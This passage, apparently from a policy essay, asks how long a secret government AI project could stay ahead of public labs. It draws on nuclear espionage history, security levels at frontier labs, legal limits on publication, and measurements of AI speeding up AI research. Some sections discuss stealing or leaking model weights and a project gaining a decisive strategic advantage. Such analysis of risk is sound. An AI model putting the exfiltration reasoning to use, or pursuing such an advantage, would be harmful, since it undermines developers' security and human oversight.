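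A classified team wouldn't announce or sell anything, so one to two years seems a reasonable guess for how long it could keep a good new training method secret. If its secrets lasted that long, the team would have to discover at least half as much as the entire public does to stay a year ahead.

### What is easy to copy

A training method is easy to copy because it often fits in a short paper. A competitor can also train its own model to imitate another model's answers, which is called distillation. The Emerging Technology Observatory found China's military buying models that developers had distilled from American ones. Only people who can put questions to a model can distil it, so a classified team with no outside users is fairly safe from distillation.

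Chips cannot be copied. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Private data is harder to protect than chips because a thief can copy it in hours, but someone without a copy cannot rediscover 20 years of intercepted messages by reasoning.

Experience is also hard to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of atomic spying, points to researchers' "taste" for promising problems, which they learn by working with other good researchers. A spy cannot pass this on in a document, but researchers who change jobs take it with them.

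A lead based on compute should outlast one based on ideas, because outsiders can find the ideas independently. But ideas are much easier to hide than a large stock of chips, which is what satellites and sales records are most likely to reveal about a secret project.

### What spies did to the American nuclear lead

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American intelligence had thought the Soviet test would most likely come in 1953.

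Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, receiving it from two sources reassured Soviet scientists that the design was not an American trick. They had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed. Spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, including plans for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

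The stolen design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best ore, and separating enough uranium for the simplest kind of bomb from the poor ore that remained would have been slow and expensive. But the poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, which the stolen design used. The Americans' failure to protect the design therefore undermined their control of uranium ore. In AI, a stolen method that needs much less compute could weaken export controls on chips in the same way.

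The US government also revealed a lot about the Manhattan Project itself. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. General Groves thought the report was harmless because it left out the most technical secrets. His critics thought its general outline would save the Soviet Union time, and the historian Michael Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve.

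*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb but that the Soviet Union would have built one within a few years anyway. Historians often estimate that spying saved one or two years. If so, the American monopoly on the bomb, which lasted four years, might have lasted five or six without it.

The United States kept its lead in atomic weapons for a time after losing the secret of the bomb. By the first Soviet test, it had well over 100 bombs and the factories to make more. A country that stole a frontier model but had few chips to run it on would be in a position similar to the Soviet Union's.

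The Americans also took four years to discover that Fuchs had handed over the design. They identified him in 1949 by decoding old Soviet telegrams. A classified AI team might likewise believe it was well ahead long after a rival had caught up.

### How well the companies guard their models

Someone who steals an AI model's trained parameters is closer to a working system than someone who steals a bomb design, because a thief with enough chips can use the parameters immediately. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours.

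Leaks can be faster still. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips. They said he had been uploading files to a personal account for about a year.

RAND has proposed five security levels for AI companies. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At level 4 it should also be able to stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and at level 5 those states' top-priority operations. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

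If the report is right, a capable foreign intelligence service has a fair chance of stealing the best models. A government that did so would have an access lead over the public and would match the company it stole from. The risk of theft would also explain why a national project might want to move the companies' work to a secure site. Harris and Harris doubt that the companies could adopt the necessary security culture themselves.

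A classified team could protect its models better, mainly because it has few users. The data centres in *Introducing Plan A* have such slow outside connections that stealing a model over the network would take decades. For a one-terabyte file to take 20 years to copy, the connection could carry no more than about 13 kilobits per second, or roughly a page of text every two seconds. That is enough for a handful of people, but not for a company with millions of customers. A slow connection would not stop a spy like Klaus Fuchs from memorising the method and passing it on.

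### Using the law to hold outsiders back

A government can also try to keep its secrets longer by stopping other people from publishing the same discoveries. In the United States, ordinary classification does little to help, because it covers only information that the government owns, controls or has paid for. A university group that independently makes the same discovery can usually publish it.

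Officials can impose secrecy orders on private inventors' patent applications, and several thousand orders are in force at any time. But officials can impose an order only after an inventor applies for a patent, and AI companies can keep a training method to themselves instead of applying. Another drawback is that the orders changed what firms worked on during the Second World War.

The government's broadest secrecy power applies to nuclear weapons. Under the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers whether Congress could pass a similar law for AI research.

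Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would be the main obstacle to ordering researchers not to publish. Such an order is a "prior restraint", which courts presume is unconstitutional. To justify one, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher doubt that the government could meet it for AI without hard evidence of harm. It would have a much stronger case for suppressing a method of breaking the encryption that banks and armies now use than for suppressing research out of a general fear of powerful AI.

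A court has tested the born secret rule only once. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The judge's order had kept the secret for about six months, but the publicity had made it obvious that the article was worth reading.

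Restricting AI research also raises the question of whether software counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. He won in two courts, but the appeals court withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms people use to train models, since researchers read and discuss them, but probably not a model's parameters, which nobody reads. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop a professor from explaining how to make one.

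They also think a licensing system for models would be more likely to survive in court than a ban on publication, provided the system had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. Officials may prefer to avoid courts altogether, because prosecuting a leak can reveal more secrets. The NSA, for example, reportedly just asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

These powers do not bind researchers in other countries. Suppose half the people who could rediscover a secret method live abroad, and how long rediscovery takes depends only on how many people are looking. Silencing every American would then at most double the time, such as from six months to a year. China's government has more control over its own researchers, but it cannot stop Americans from publishing.

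### Signs that a government had pulled ahead

A small team with one good idea might leave no trace at all. A general lead of a year or more would be harder to hide, and outsiders could look for the following:

- Several hundred thousand advanced chips that no known owner accounts for, especially if companies are complaining about late deliveries at the same time.
- A very large data centre, or a large part of one, with no known customers.
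- Dozens of senior researchers leaving the frontier companies within a few months without naming a new employer, or large numbers of company staff suddenly applying for security clearances.
- Officials losing interest in early access to company models. The US government's efforts to get such access in 2026 suggest that it had nothing better.
- Unexplained changes to official standards or software that make sense only years later, as happened with DES and SHA.
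- Secrecy orders or requests for silence on one narrow subject. This is a weaker sign, because the government may have only just heard about the discovery from someone else.

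## Whether AI that does AI research would widen a small lead

A secret training method gives a classified team an advantage until outsiders have it too. An AI system that does AI research could be worth more, because it could help build a better system, which would then do the research even faster. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. If most AI research worked this way, the team with the best system might improve fastest, and a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody could close it. The record since 2023, in which rivals usually caught up within about three months, would then be a poor guide to future leads.

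Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could happen quickly. Soon after AI can do all the work of AI researchers, developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Software progress also would not have to wait for new chip factories.

### What a three-month lead is worth

If the leader's capability doubles every d months and a rival follows the same path L months behind, the leader is always 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival.

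| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A lead in months can be converted into a ratio of capability only if capability is measured by a quantity that can double, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can finish. Index points can't be used because their zero is arbitrary. Task length has recently doubled about every four months, so an AI with a three-month lead can now finish tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival can. If task length doubled every month, the same three-month lead would let the leading AI finish 16-day tasks when its rival could finish two-day tasks.

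Faster progress therefore makes the same lead matter more, but it does not necessarily make the lead longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, once confused the two when he argued that a project could hoard enough ideas to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if AI improved gradually. He corrects the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, noting that if everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

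### When the lead itself would grow

The lead grows only if the leader's gains speed up its own research more than its rivals' research. Even a strong feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, may not widen the lead if rivals get the same feedback a little later.

Suppose two identical companies start three months apart. Each company's rate of progress depends only on how good its own AI is. That rate starts at 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and doubles with every 14 points gained, an assumption chosen only for illustration.

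| | When the second company starts | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in index points | 3.8 | 17 |
| Months to close the gap at the second company's current pace | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Months it actually takes | 3 | 3 |

The gap in capability more than quadruples, but the second company still reaches every level exactly three months after the first. The delay grows only if something holds the follower back, such as a shortage of chips. If the follower can copy methods, or buy better chips than the leader had at the same stage, the delay shrinks.

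The most detailed published model of how such a lead evolves comes from RAND. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leading and a following group of countries. Once any temporary head start is over, the gap in technology x (the logarithm of the ratio between the two) changes at the rate

λx + βz,

where z is the gap in how widely the two use AI, and β is how much that use improves the technology. If λ is negative, the follower tends to catch up. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves about every five years if nothing else affects it. If λ is positive, the leader's better AI widens the gap by itself.

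Sytsma bases his highest value of λ on four assumptions. AI software now improves by a factor of two every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automation makes that four times as fast. Half of the improvement in software counts towards x, and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. That gives

λ ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5,

at which the gap doubles about every 17 months.

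The main assumption is that only the leader has automated research. If the follower's research also became four times as fast, the 4 − 1 in the formula would become 4 − 4, and this source of divergence would disappear. The calculation also works poorly for small leads. Sytsma uses the difference between two growth rates as the rate at which an existing gap compounds, but these are equal only if the leader is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower. For a smaller lead, the model probably understates how fast a team with sole use of automated research would pull away.

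In Sytsma's model, a lead can also grow without recursive self-improvement. Wider use of AI may produce data that improves it, and better AI may attract more use. If this loop is strong enough, the gap widens even though methods spread. Income from AI can also pay for hardware that the follower cannot afford. Sytsma tried a wide range of strengths for the data loop because nobody has measured how strong it is.

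### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

Anthropic has published the most evidence on this. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also does not show whether Claude has made the company's research any faster.

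Anthropic's threshold for how much AI speeds up progress is two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, the company said it did not think its models had reached that point, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* But METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, calls it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July.

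On 5 November METR published a newer measurement, after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results:

- In October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
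- On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in computing capacity did not cause the change. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but calls that number very uncertain.

If Anthropic went from 14 points a year to 28, a three-month lead would grow from 3.5 points to 7.

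METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

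Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity as one reason for the redactions. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He evidently thinks that rivals do not yet know everything Anthropic knows about automating research and could use what they are missing, which bears on how long a lead can last.

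Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. METR's higher estimate depends on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three of them between July and October. If a classified team were speeding up in the same way, public test results would not show it.

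### A doubled pace and a self-sustaining one

Progress can double in speed and then stay at the new pace. A small lead would become enormous only if each improvement brought the next one sooner.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this would happen. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps improving faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. It requires that

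(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in capability from better methods) > 1.

They put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort going into research had each grown about threefold a year. They used Epoch AI's data to put the last term at 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point has to make AI research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

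To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues noted that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic had when it launched its coding tool in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, and conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

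METR's finding came seven weeks after the paper but does not contradict it. Anthropic's computing capacity was still growing, so its pace could double even if the feedback was too weak to continue without that growth. The two results are not fully independent, because the paper's lead author works at METR.

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold gain with their best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls, and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and the way the company framed the questions. The new model is probably more than 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even a real twelvefold gain would average less than 15 per cent per point. But the gain per point could have risen recently, and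 the return on the latest few points matters more now than the average.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, is more worried. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reads the results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is a reason to doubt that the acceleration was compounding in September, but their inputs are too rough to rule out compounding in 2027.

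### What could keep the lead small

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. People can also slow research. At Anthropic, human review of Claude's code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

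A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged, the whole job takes

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time. A twelvefold gain for individual researchers is therefore compatible with METR's estimate that the company as a whole is about twice as fast. Even if AI did its 55 per cent instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast as before.

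AI may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reported that the agents, which started from a recent record and could each spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions.

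This is one small, heavily optimised task, and newer models may do better at it. In its November assessment, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. METR was not confident about this because it had changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles.

The speed-up may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. A team could then gain a large lead in those areas and a much smaller one in general capability.

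Rivals are also automating their research, which undermines Sytsma's main assumption. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says all the major American AI companies are doing so at the same time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher went from using almost no AI in February to about $600 worth a day by late August.

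### What a classified team would need

Under the earlier formula, s × T, the size of a secret lead depends heavily on who gets the automation. A team that discovers half as much as the public and keeps each result secret for two years is one year ahead. Suppose that automation doubles the pace of research, and that outsiders who work twice as fast rediscover secrets in half the time.

| Who becomes twice as fast | s | T | Eventual lead |
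|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Only the classified team | 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| Only the public | 0.25 | 12 months | 3 months |

If everyone speeds up, the team's lead in months halves, although the gap is still 14 index points. The lead in months grows only if the team alone uses automated research. For that to happen, a classified team would need the best models and enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas, and its rivals would have to have neither.

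A secret government team would first have difficulty getting the most capable models. Anthropic's researchers work with systems that the company has not released, while the government's early access mostly covers models that are nearly ready for release. A team using those models would have weaker automated researchers than the company that supplied them.

A large intelligence agency could afford to run the models. At OpenAI's $600 a day per researcher, AI assistance for 1,000 researchers would cost about $220 million a year. Experiments would be a bigger problem, because they need the same scarce chips as everything else. A team with few users and no sales would also lack the data and income that widen a lead in Sytsma's model.

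Automation would help the state more than the companies in one respect, because governments have trouble hiring AI researchers, and copies of a model don't need a salary or a clearance. A classified team of 50 people with enough chips might do work that now takes hundreds. Fewer people would know its secrets, so leaks would be less likely. As the shortage of researchers became less important, the state's shortage of chips and frontier models would matter more.

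For now, using AI to do AI research helps the companies most, because they have the models, the chips and the staff who know how to use them. It does not clearly help one company more than another, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been nearly level and both are automating their research.

A state that took over one leading AI company would gain its models and chips but would still have at least one rival. If it merged the leading companies or stopped the rest from developing AI, it could also deprive its domestic rivals of automated research. A voluntary slowdown could have a similar effect. If the companies stopped development for six months, a secret team that was four months behind and kept working at their former pace would end up two months ahead.

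A US project that took over the leading American companies would still have foreign rivals. Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average, so the project would start with roughly that lead. If the length of tasks that AI can finish kept doubling every four months, the project's AI could finish tasks about three times as long as its Chinese rivals' AI could. If the length doubled every month, the same seven-month lead would let the project's AI finish tasks 128 times as long.
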